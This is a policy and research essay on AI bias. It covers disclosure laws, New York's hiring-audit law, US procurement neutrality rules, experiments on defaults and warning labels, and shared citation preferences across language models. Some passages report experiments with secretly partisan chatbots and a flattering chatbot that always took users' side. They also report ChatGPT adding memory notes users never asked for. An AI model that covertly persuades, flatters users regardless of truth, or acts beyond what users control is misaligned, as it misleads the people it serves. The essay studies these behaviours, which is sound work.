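Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change the parameters.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which has applied since July 2020, protects sellers and website owners. Article 5 requires marketplaces and search engines to describe the main parameters behind their rankings and why these matter more than others. They must also explain whether businesses can pay to influence their position, but they need not reveal their algorithms. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing most of the regulation because newer laws overlap with it.

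These rules require disclosure of how a system works, but not of the results it produces. In the example from Singh and Joachims, a site could truthfully explain that it ranks applicants by the share of employers who consider them relevant, without revealing that the women get about 45% less exposure than the men. A list of parameters can also miss preferences that nobody programmed. The agents that favoured Walmart had no setting for Walmart, so their developers would have had to run an experiment like Song and colleagues' to find the preference.

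### Labels on AI news answers

People have most often proposed disclosure for news. In January 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, called for standard "nutrition labels" on AI-generated news to show what kinds of sources an answer draws on. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites on criteria such as whether they correct their errors, already uses that name for its ratings.

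A list of sources helps a reader check one answer but reveals little about a model's slant. Suppose an assistant uses three sources per answer and ought to choose equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Even if it does, about 30% of its answers will have no right-leaning source, by chance. If it chooses right-leaning outlets only a tenth of the time, about 73% will have none. A reader who sees a single answer with no right-leaning source therefore can't tell whether the assistant is biased.

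A label disclosing the slant would need a figure based on many answers, for example that 10% of the assistant's political sources last month leaned right. The company would have to document the bias before it could print this figure, and somebody would have to decide which outlets count as right-leaning. It is unclear whether readers would take any notice of the label.

### New York's hiring audits

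New York City has run the longest trial of publishing a bias and leaving it in place. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer who uses one must publish the results of an independent bias audit every year and tell applicants about the tool.

The audits report impact ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is

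0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with that law, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

The law relies instead on applicants avoiding employers with poor audit results, and on employers wanting better ones. Neither can happen if employers publish nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a problem the paper calls "null compliance". The law covers a tool only if its output carries enough weight in the decision, for example more than any other factor, and employers judge this for themselves. Two companies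 could therefore use the same software and only one would have to publish an audit.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, while a published low ratio could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. The employers who publish may therefore be the ones with the best figures. In the reports the students found, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

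Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding, because they counted single ratios and a report typically contains dozens. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

Even a good ratio can be unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 20 people in the example above did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced them instead, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those people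 resembled the other applicants, the figure would be 28%.

For tools that score applicants, the law's audit instead reports the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, even if 18 of the top 20 scorers are men. If the employer interviews only those 20, the women's selection rate is one-ninth of the men's.

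Impact ratios also measure only one kind of fairness. Suppose 50 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women hold a licence the job requires. A tool that advances exactly the licensed applicants has a ratio of 0.8 and has made no mistakes. To reach a ratio of 1 without turning away any licensed men, it would have to advance ten unlicensed women. A reader who sees only the ratio cannot distinguish this tool from one that has the same ratio because it rejects ten qualified women.

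The rules also largely let auditors decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Some of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues read used randomly generated scores instead of real ones. Others could pool data from several employers, so an applicant often couldn't tell how the tool treated people at the company they were applying to. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when the demographic data were missing for most applicants.

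In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations where the city had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. A summary of the audit that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted says that the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (DCI sells these audits.)

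Much of this failure comes from how the city wrote and enforced the law, so it doesn't prove that documentation can't work. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the authorities before they use a tool, and that the authorities keep all the audits in one public place. Employers could then no longer avoid the law by staying silent.

### Neutrality rules for US government contracts

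The US government's rules accept documents as evidence that a model is neutral. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets out two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. Truth-seeking means that a model should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". On its face, this exception lets developers disclose a slant instead of correcting it, as long as the user can easily see it.

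The guidance for agencies followed in December 2025, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for

- an acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources that help people use the model properly, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

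An agency can ask for more information if it thinks the use requires it. This can include the system prompts that set how the model handles disputed questions, the content the model filters out, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also include the methods and results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts. A reseller may have to describe its own modifications.

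The basic list doesn't specifically include a measurement of political slant, although a model card might. The information goes to the agency, not necessarily to the public. Vendors face some pressure to correct their models, because an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to fix a violation. But the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the guidance as fairly limited, since it bars no particular model and mainly requires information.

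Two objections published in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, are that vendors evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get a "free pass". The first is fair for the basic list. The second is slightly overstated, because under the guidance agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and two have since taken different approaches. In May, the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) introduced a contract clause that requires contractors to correct bias as well as provide documents. Unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, the model's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. Contractors must test for bias, supply summaries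 on request, and fix any systematic bias the government identifies, at their own expense. The department can withhold payment if they don't.

This clause is stricter than the order because it covers unintended slants and makes no exception for slants that the user can easily see. It also gives no figure for how much slant is too much. Taken literally, its ban on disadvantaging any viewpoint would protect the view that vaccines cause autism, but the clause also requires accuracy, so the model would have to contradict that view.

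The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, took the opposite approach. It published drafts of its own clause on 6 March and 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma" that AI systems must not favour (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). Companies objected that the term "unbiased AI principles" was vague. A trade group complained that contractors who only operate a model cannot generally guarantee its neutrality (quoted in Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026).

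According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final version mostly drops the term, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley.

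Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about any change that materially increases a model's output bias. This fits the argument for keeping a bias known and stable, because an agency that has learned to allow for a bias needs to know when it changes. But to comply, a contractor needs an earlier measurement of the bias and a standard to measure it against. If an update reduces the share of women among the nurses a model portrays from 90% to 60%, its bias has decreased if the standard is an equal split but increased if the standard is the actual workforce.

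### What leaving the bias in place costs

A published bias still favours the same people. Suppose an agent picks a large shop over a small one in 70% of ties, and 5% of shoppers heed a warning and choose evenly instead. The large shop's share falls to

0.95 · 70% + 0.05 · 50% = 69%.

The small shop gains one sale in a hundred. Documentation might help the shop more than disclosure, because a single business that reads it and re-ranks the results can change what all of that business's customers see. But no business has to re-rank the results, and one that profits from the bias has no reason to.

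People who call for transparency often assume somebody will read the documents. Wright and colleagues found that New York's audits were of limited value to ordinary job seekers, partly because they were hard to find and use. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours locating and processing the audits.

However, a record can be useful even if few people read it. Gerchick and colleagues compiled the audits into a public data set, then used it to show how much the missing data mattered and recommend changes to the law. They could not have done this if employers had corrected their tools privately and published nothing. Publication also makes later correction possible, since a developer needs to know a model's current rate before moving it toward a target. If people agree on a target in five years, they can use old records to see how far each model was from it and whether the gap was growing.

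Disclosure works only if the records survive. Gerchick and colleagues noticed employers or auditors replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the history. They want employers to keep every version online.

### What a useful record would include

*LLM Bias* advises organisations to write down each threshold they set for acceptable bias, with the reasons, the trade-offs they considered and the people who approved it. Gerchick and colleagues ask for version numbers, dates, machine-readable files and error ranges that allow for missing data. These are sensible requirements for any record, but when the standard is contested, the record should also list the standards the developer considered and rejected.

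A record for the invented citation model, which gives the ten famous papers 30% of its citations, could look like this.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and task | Version 2.1, suggesting references for a literature review |
| Standard | Every suitable paper has the same chance, so the famous papers should get 10% |
| Size and direction | 20 points too many citations to famous papers |
| Uncertainty | About 3 points either way, from a test of 1,000 citations |
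| Alternative rejected | Matching researchers, who give the famous papers 45% |
| Result under the alternative | 15 points too few citations to famous papers |
| Reason for the choice | The tool should help people find work they don't already know |
| Next measurement | At every update, with old records kept online |

The rows on the rejected alternative show readers who think a model should cite as researchers do that this model cites famous papers too little by that standard, and by how much. Without those rows, readers would learn only that it cites famous papers too much. The developer can't measure against every standard and still has to choose some. But adding another usually takes little work, because the developer can compare the same 1,000 citations with a second target without running the model again.

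## Whether people use the controls and heed the warnings

Defaults, user-set norms and disclosure depend much more on ordinary users than documentation does. A default accommodates people's differences only if those who dislike it change it, and a warning has no effect unless people act on it. Researchers have run many experiments on both, but most were short, and the largest body of evidence on defaults is not about AI.

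### How strongly defaults hold

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 data sets from experiments on defaults, with 73,675 people. In a typical experiment, one group has to tick a box to get something, such as a retirement plan, and another group has to tick a box to avoid it. Making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83), or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices.

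The effect of defaults was positive and statistically significant in 46 data sets, not significant in ten, and significantly negative in two. Defaults worked better for consumer choices than for environmental ones. They also worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo, which is probably how many people see a chatbot's original settings.

Averages like this can be too high if researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, but they advise caution because the studies differ so much. A later dispute concerned a larger collection of 447 effects of "nudges", changes in how a choice is presented, including defaults, with an original average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication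 bias*, corrected for unpublished results and got an average of 0.04. For the class of nudges that includes defaults, their correction reduced the average from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 if they kept only the most precise estimate from each study. They call the evidence for this class undecided.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the correction assumes the true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. An average near zero would then imply that nudges backfire about as often as they work, yet 91% of the estimates were positive. Either researchers hid many failures or nudges rarely backfire, and the data cannot show which. Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37, but only for the positive results, and leaving out the negative ones is bound to raise the average. The blog Data Colada argues that both the original and corrected averages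 mean little because the studies have so little in common.

A developer would learn more from an experiment that resembles its own case and includes a group with no default. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation experiment that included such a group. When the default was not to donate, 42% of people chose to donate, compared with 82% when donating was the default. A third group had to choose with nothing preselected, and 79% chose to donate. Without the third group, the experiment could not have shown that most people were willing to donate, or that the first default deterred many of them while the second changed little.

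Reviews of the experiments mostly find that a default works about as well when people are told about it, though most of those experiments took place online with little at stake.

### Who changes the settings

Large platforms in the EU must offer a feed that is not based on profiling, but they do not appear to have published how many people use it. The rights group Liberties complains that the platforms' risk reports contain no baseline figures for judging their measures. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* also mentions a lack of robust data.

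Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. If only 2% of users chose the feed without profiling, the other 98% might be satisfied, might not know about it, or might find it too much trouble. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* calls the usefulness of a completely non-personalised feed "quite debatable", so some people may have tried it and gone back. But GFF (2025), a German civil rights group, complained with Bits of Freedom and two other organisations that Meta made the option hard to choose and keep, as the Dutch court later found. Some platforms make it easier. LinkedIn lets people switch temporarily or permanently, and the Finnish fund Sitra gave the control five out of five in *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*.

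In a 2024 poll reported in The Brussels Times' *Fix our feed*, 55% of EU residents said they were not comfortable with behavioural profiling. This is evidence that satisfaction isn't the whole explanation, but people often tell pollsters they dislike things they go on using.

Meta has the data from the Dutch case to test whether inconvenience kept people from using the feed without profiling. By its account, about 4% of users got the court-ordered changes some two months after everyone else. If use of that feed rose during those two months among the other users but not among the 4%, inconvenience had been deterring people. The comparison would be especially convincing if Meta chose the 4% at random.

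Companies have published even less about chatbots. There seem to be no public figures on how many people have changed a chatbot's personality, chosen its sources or written custom instructions. The closest evidence is about ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps about a user for later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 additions to these notes and found that users had directly commanded only 4.64% of them, about 330. ChatGPT added the rest on its own from what people mentioned, although OpenAI's help page told users, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers".

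This figure counts notes rather than people. Someone who gives ChatGPT one instruction and then chats for hours may end up with one deliberate note and twenty automatic ones, and be happy with all of them. The finding does suggest that chatbots adapt to their users mostly by relying on preferences they have inferred.

### Satisfied, or just staying put?

A field experiment modelled on the organ donation study could test whether people keep a default setting out of satisfaction or inertia. Suppose a shopping agent has a setting A that favours well-known shops and a setting B that picks at random among equally good offers. The company starts a third of its new users on A and a third on B, gives both groups the same visible switch, and makes the remaining third choose a setting before they start. Three months later it counts how many people in each group have A. The table shows two invented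 outcomes.

| Starting point | Share with A if most people want A | Share with A if most people stay put |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a switch | 95% | 95% |
| B, with a switch | 85% | 10% |
| Must choose | 90% | 50% |

An ordinary uptake figure provides only the first row, which is the same in both columns. To learn why people don't switch, the company could add one group that gets a message about the switch and another that gets an easier switch. More switching in the first group would suggest that people hadn't known about the switch, and more in the second would suggest that they had found it inconvenient. The two settings would otherwise have to work equally well, because missing functions, like those Bits of Freedom complained about, could make people avoid a setting they prefer.

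The first column would support a default that people can override, because most people who disliked B got rid of it. The second would weaken that case considerably, because the company's choice would in practice decide what nearly everyone had. The company would then need to defend A or B as a standard. The case for letting users set the norm would be strongest if people who had to choose split about evenly and still wanted their choice after trying both settings, since any single default would then disappoint about half of them.

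### Warnings on biased search results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues ran the best-known test of warnings about a biased ranking, reported in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017). They asked 3,600 people, most of them American, to choose between David Cameron and Ed Miliband in Britain's 2015 election. Participants read short biographies, said how they would vote, and then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages. The pages favouring Cameron came first for a third of participants, those favouring Miliband came first for another third, and the two kinds alternated for the rest.

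Some participants saw no alert, some saw a banner showing which candidate the ranking favoured, and some saw the banner plus a mark beside each result.

| Alert | Rise in votes for the favoured candidate | People who showed they had noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Banner and a mark beside each result | 13.8% | 23.4% |

The middle column is easy to misread because it gives the candidate's gain in votes after the search as a percentage of his votes before it. If 50 people in 100 supported him at first, a rise of 39% would bring him to about 70, so the ranking would have added about 20 supporters. Epstein and Robertson first reported the effect in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), with shifts of 20% or more. Zweig notes in *Watching the watchers* that Epstein has since spoken of shifting "as many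 as 80% of voters" in some groups. On this measure, a rise of 80% from the same starting point would mean 40 more supporters in every 100 people.

The detailed alert, a small change to the page, removed about two-thirds of the effect. Only alternating the results prevented it entirely. This favours correction over disclosure where people accept equal shares of space, as most would for two candidates in a close race. Alternating the results helps less when there are seven parties and people disagree about how much space each deserves.

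The participants also had little reason to care who won, and many knew little about Miliband. Voters with firm opinions might be harder to sway and might also pay less attention to a banner.

### Noticing the bias without a warning

People who notice a bias on their own do not seem to be protected from it. In the search experiment, among people who saw no alert, those who noticed the bias shifted more than those who did not (67.9% against 36.8%). With the banner, those who noticed shifted somewhat less. Epstein and colleagues did not control who noticed, so other differences between people could explain both results. For example, people who read more of the biased pages might be both more persuaded and more likely to notice the bias.

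*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found something similar with chatbots. The researchers recruited 299 American Democrats and Republicans to talk with a version of GPT-3.5 secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot, and then revised it.

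Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. The chatbots also shifted participants' opinions on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, often away from their own party's position.

Nobody received a warning, but 54% of the people with a biased chatbot said afterwards that it was probably or definitely biased. Their opinions shifted about as much as those of people who hadn't noticed the bias. The comparison included only about 190 people, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from noticing. Being persuaded may also make people less likely to call the chatbot biased, which would distort the comparison.

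People who said they knew more about AI than most were less affected in one part of the experiment, and there were weaker signs of this elsewhere. Fisher and colleagues suggest that teaching people about AI could be a good defence. The evidence for this is weak because the researchers did not test teaching. Giving half the participants a lesson first would be a much better test.

### Labels on live chatbots

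Three experiments put warnings on live conversations with chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had a chatbot argue for one of 60 British policies, chosen because chatbots had been persuasive on them before. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot always took their side.

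| Experiment | People | Warning | Change in the chatbot's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 1,500 in the UK | The content is AI-generated | None found |
| | | The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | Cut by about half |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | 2,144 in the US | AI systems can be biased | None found |
| | | ChatGPT leans against your party | Cut by 23% |
| | | The same, plus its chief executive's political ties | Cut by 28% |
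| Ibrahim and colleagues | 2,610 recruited online | The chatbot is AI | None found |
| | | It may agree with you even when you are wrong | No reliable cut |

The labels that only identified the chatbot as AI failed, probably because they told people nothing new. In the British experiment, at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI, including those who saw no label. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that labels also failed on written policy messages.

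Telling people which way a chatbot leaned worked better. In the British experiment, the chatbot moved people about 13 points on a 100-point scale when it had no label or only the AI label, and 6.3 points when people could also read its instructions. But this label quoted real instructions to persuade. An unintended slant, such as the shopping agents' preference for Walmart, doesn't come from instructions, so a label would have to report a measured rate. These experiments did not test whether shoppers would react as strongly to a percentage as people do to evidence of a plan to persuade them.

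The American experiment shows that a warning can also block good information. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, was arguing for the consensus among economists. With no warning, 34.4% of people completely abandoned the mistaken belief, compared with 22.1% of those who got the stronger warning. The researchers told Republicans that ChatGPT leaned left and Democrats that the same model leaned right, and both groups became harder to persuade. A warning can therefore reduce a chatbot's influence without describing its slant accurately, and someone could use the same method to get people to ignore a balanced chatbot.

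The flattering chatbot was harder to counteract. The warnings slightly lowered people's trust in it, by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but people stayed about as convinced that they were right and were no more willing to make up. The warnings may still have had a small benefit, since the confidence interval for how right people felt includes a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the warnings didn't change that feeling. If this is right, labels may be least useful for models that match users' own views, because people don't much want to argue with an answer they like.

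Each of these participants had only one conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that their label might lose its effect as people get used to it.

### When the adviser knows about the disclosure

Disclosure can also change the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore paid people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar they had seen only briefly. Advisers who had examined the jar closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high. Advisers paid for high estimates suggested values about $4 higher when they knew their conflict of interest would be disclosed than when it would stay secret. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough, and earned less than they would have without disclosure.

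The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected listeners to discount their advice, or because they felt that misleading people was acceptable once they had been warned. The same researchers found further evidence of harmful effects from disclosure in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). However, in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers decline the conflict of interest, and more did so when they would have to disclose it.

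The chatbot experiments could not have detected an effect like the one in the coin study, because the researchers kept the chatbot's instructions the same whatever warning people saw. If labels halved the influence of a persuasive chatbot, the company selling it could train it to push harder, or might drop the slant, as the advisers in the 2014 study dropped their conflicts. British participants who read the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, which gives a company some reason to drop the slant.

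A convincing trial of labels would therefore run for months and let companies respond. It should include balanced answers as well as slanted ones, since a label may stay up after an update has removed the slant. Suppose slanted answers move readers 12 points and balanced answers move them 2. A good label would reduce the effect of slanted answers to nearly 2 points without changing the effect of balanced ones. If it still did so after six months, disclosure would be a serious alternative to correction. If the effect of slanted answers rose again, or readers came to distrust balanced answers too, the case for correcting the model would be stronger. Neither result would be strong evidence against documentation, which doesn't rely on ordinary users.

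## Whether a shared bias does harm if it is left alone

A bias too small to bother any one user could still affect a whole field if all models share it. If they all overlook the same good paper, switching to another company's model won't help anyone find it. A developer can argue for leaving a bias in place because no single model decides what people read or buy, but that argument assumes other models don't have the same bias.

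Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on several that produce similar decisions. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

### Reasonable choices that add up badly

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without a disaster and even when the shared algorithm is better than the judgement it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is available to both firms and more accurate than either firm's own ranking.

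Suppose there is one outstanding candidate among many ordinary ones. Each firm's recruiters have a 60% chance of spotting her, independently of the other firm, and the algorithm has an 80% chance. If both firms use the algorithm, it spots her for both or for neither, so one of them hires her 80% of the time. If both rely on their recruiters, the chance that at least one firm spots her is

1 − 0.4 · 0.4 = 84%.

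Yet neither firm gains by giving up the algorithm. When both use it, each has a 40% chance of hiring her. If one firm went back to its recruiters while its rival kept the algorithm, its chance would be 60% when it hired first and 12% when it hired second, or 36% on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of accuracy in the firms' own judgement there is an algorithm that creates this trap.

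In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied a harm they call outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. Systems trained on the same data reliably produced more of this harm. Results for systems built on the same large model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted the model.

In hiring, the number of jobs limits this harm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Once one firm has hired the top-ranked applicant, the next has to choose someone ranked lower. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare.

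Hedden and Raghavan accept that exclusion is a bigger worry where everyone can choose the same item, as when the Oscars, Cannes and the BAFTAs all honour the same actor. Citations are similar, because any number of authors can cite the same paper.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about learning most compelling. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two options and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option starts with a run of bad luck, everyone who sees that record abandons it and never discovers the mistake. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all go wrong, and the paper proves that they identify the better option more often over a long enough period. The same problem could affect a neglected research paper, because nobody builds on it and its ideas go untested. A little randomness, or enough people with different tastes, can prevent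 the problem even under a single algorithm.

### Eleven models with similar taste

Alemohammad and colleagues tested whether models share a bias in what they cite. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a large one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded classics and very obscure work. The models saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented surnames, reassigned years, and no journals or citation counts.

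The researchers gave 120 prompts to eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each prompt contained a list of 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and instructions to write a short review or a position piece citing at most ten of them. The researchers used random picks from the same lists as their baseline.

With random picks, the 12 most-cited of the 120 papers received 15.6% of the citations. This is more than 10% because the top 12 are the papers chosen more often by chance. With the models, the top 12 received between 23.3% and 30.2%. Each paper appeared in about 30 prompts, yet every model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited. A paper with a one-in-three chance of being cited in each prompt would go uncited in all 30 only about once in 190,000 tries.

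The models also largely agreed on which papers to favour. For each model, the researchers calculated how much more or less often than chance it cited each paper. One common pattern explained 68 to 73% of the variation across the eleven models. Models from different companies agreed almost as closely as models from the same company (average correlations of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.77 to 0.83). When all eleven models answered the same prompt, 19% of the papers on offer received no citations. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers, the figure would have been about 1%.

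The models' preferences followed the papers' subject matter, favouring work on core methods and theory over applications such as 3D object detection. Rewording every title and abstract without changing the meaning hardly changed GPT-5 mini's preferences. When the researchers paired the titles and abstracts with different invented authors and years, the preferences stayed with the text. The models may have absorbed researchers' citation habits during training, or they may have converged on similar ideas of what a citable paper looks like, but the experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

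### Why mixing models helps so little

A university could try to offset the slant by sending each request to a model picked at random from several companies. This cancels only the preferences that the models don't share. Suppose a paper should be cited a third of the time. If one model cites it 60% of the time and another 6%, picking between them at random gives an average of 33%, but if both cite it 60% of the time, the average is still 60%.

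Alemohammad and colleagues calculated how much of the excess concentration would remain, taking the average single model as 100%.

| Models used | Excess concentration left |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 100% |
| All eleven in equal shares | 72% |
| The least concentrated model alone | 60% |
| The best mixture | 55% |

The best mixture uses only the three models that concentrate least, so most of its advantage comes from dropping the others. Adding more models would not help much either. With L models in equal shares, the excess is roughly

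S + D/L,

where S is the part they share and D is the part on which they differ. The figures of 100% for one model and 72% for eleven make S about 69%. Even a hundred models as similar as these would therefore leave about 69% of the excess.

### What the experts chose

To check whether any competent reader would favour the same papers, the researchers gave 53 of the prompts to eight people who knew the field. These people only selected papers, while the models had also written text, so the researchers reran the models on selection alone.

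| Who chose | Share of citations to the top tenth | Share with random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Models writing a piece | 24.5–31.9% | 18.7% |
| Models only selecting | 22.9–34.5% | About 18.2% |

The experts showed no detectable shared preference. By the researchers' estimate, any such preference was at most about 7.5% as strong as the average model's. But one person completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so the result mostly reflects that person's choices. It is also slightly odd, because an expert who consistently thought some papers better than others would have departed from chance too. Perhaps the papers were about equally suitable, or perhaps the experts didn't choose very carefully. Paying thirty experts to complete the full set and explain each choice in a sentence would help settle this.

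### Is indifference a sensible standard?

Random choice is usually more useful as a baseline than as a goal, but it seems a more reasonable goal than usual here because the papers were so alike. Every prompt named the same broad topic, and all the papers had a moderate number of citations. Without the limit of ten, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers available, and their choices no longer differed detectably from chance. They apparently treated most of the papers as worth citing, and their shared preferences mattered only when the number of citations was limited.

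Someone who thinks equally good papers deserve equal credit could reasonably call this a fault. But if only readers matter, one could reply that the neglected papers may be worth citing and still be worse than the ones cited instead. Blind ratings of the neglected papers would test that reply. If the papers turned out to be just as good, readers would have lost little from any single choice, but researchers in the field would keep hearing about the same dozen papers for no good reason.

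### Repeated use

Language models increasingly read papers that other models helped to write. Alemohammad and colleagues simulated an extreme version of this with eight models from OpenAI and Google. They left out the Claude models, which kept exceeding the limit of ten citations. After each round, they added the 120 papers a model had just written to that model's pool and drew the next round's prompts from it. By the twelfth round the pool held 1,440 papers, and a typical prompt included only two or three of the original 120.

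The models cited an original paper 33% of the time it appeared in the first round and 63% of the time in the last. The originals' share of all citations still fell from 100% to 15.6%, because they made up only about 8% of the final pool. Even so, they received nearly twice their proportional share. (The 15.6% matches the figure for random picks above by coincidence.)

A fixed preference could cause the rise, since a favoured paper is more likely to be cited when it appears with fewer other favoured papers. The researchers checked this by comparing each original paper with itself within a single round. In the model with the strongest effect, a paper's chance of being cited fell by about three percentage points for each additional original paper in the same prompt.

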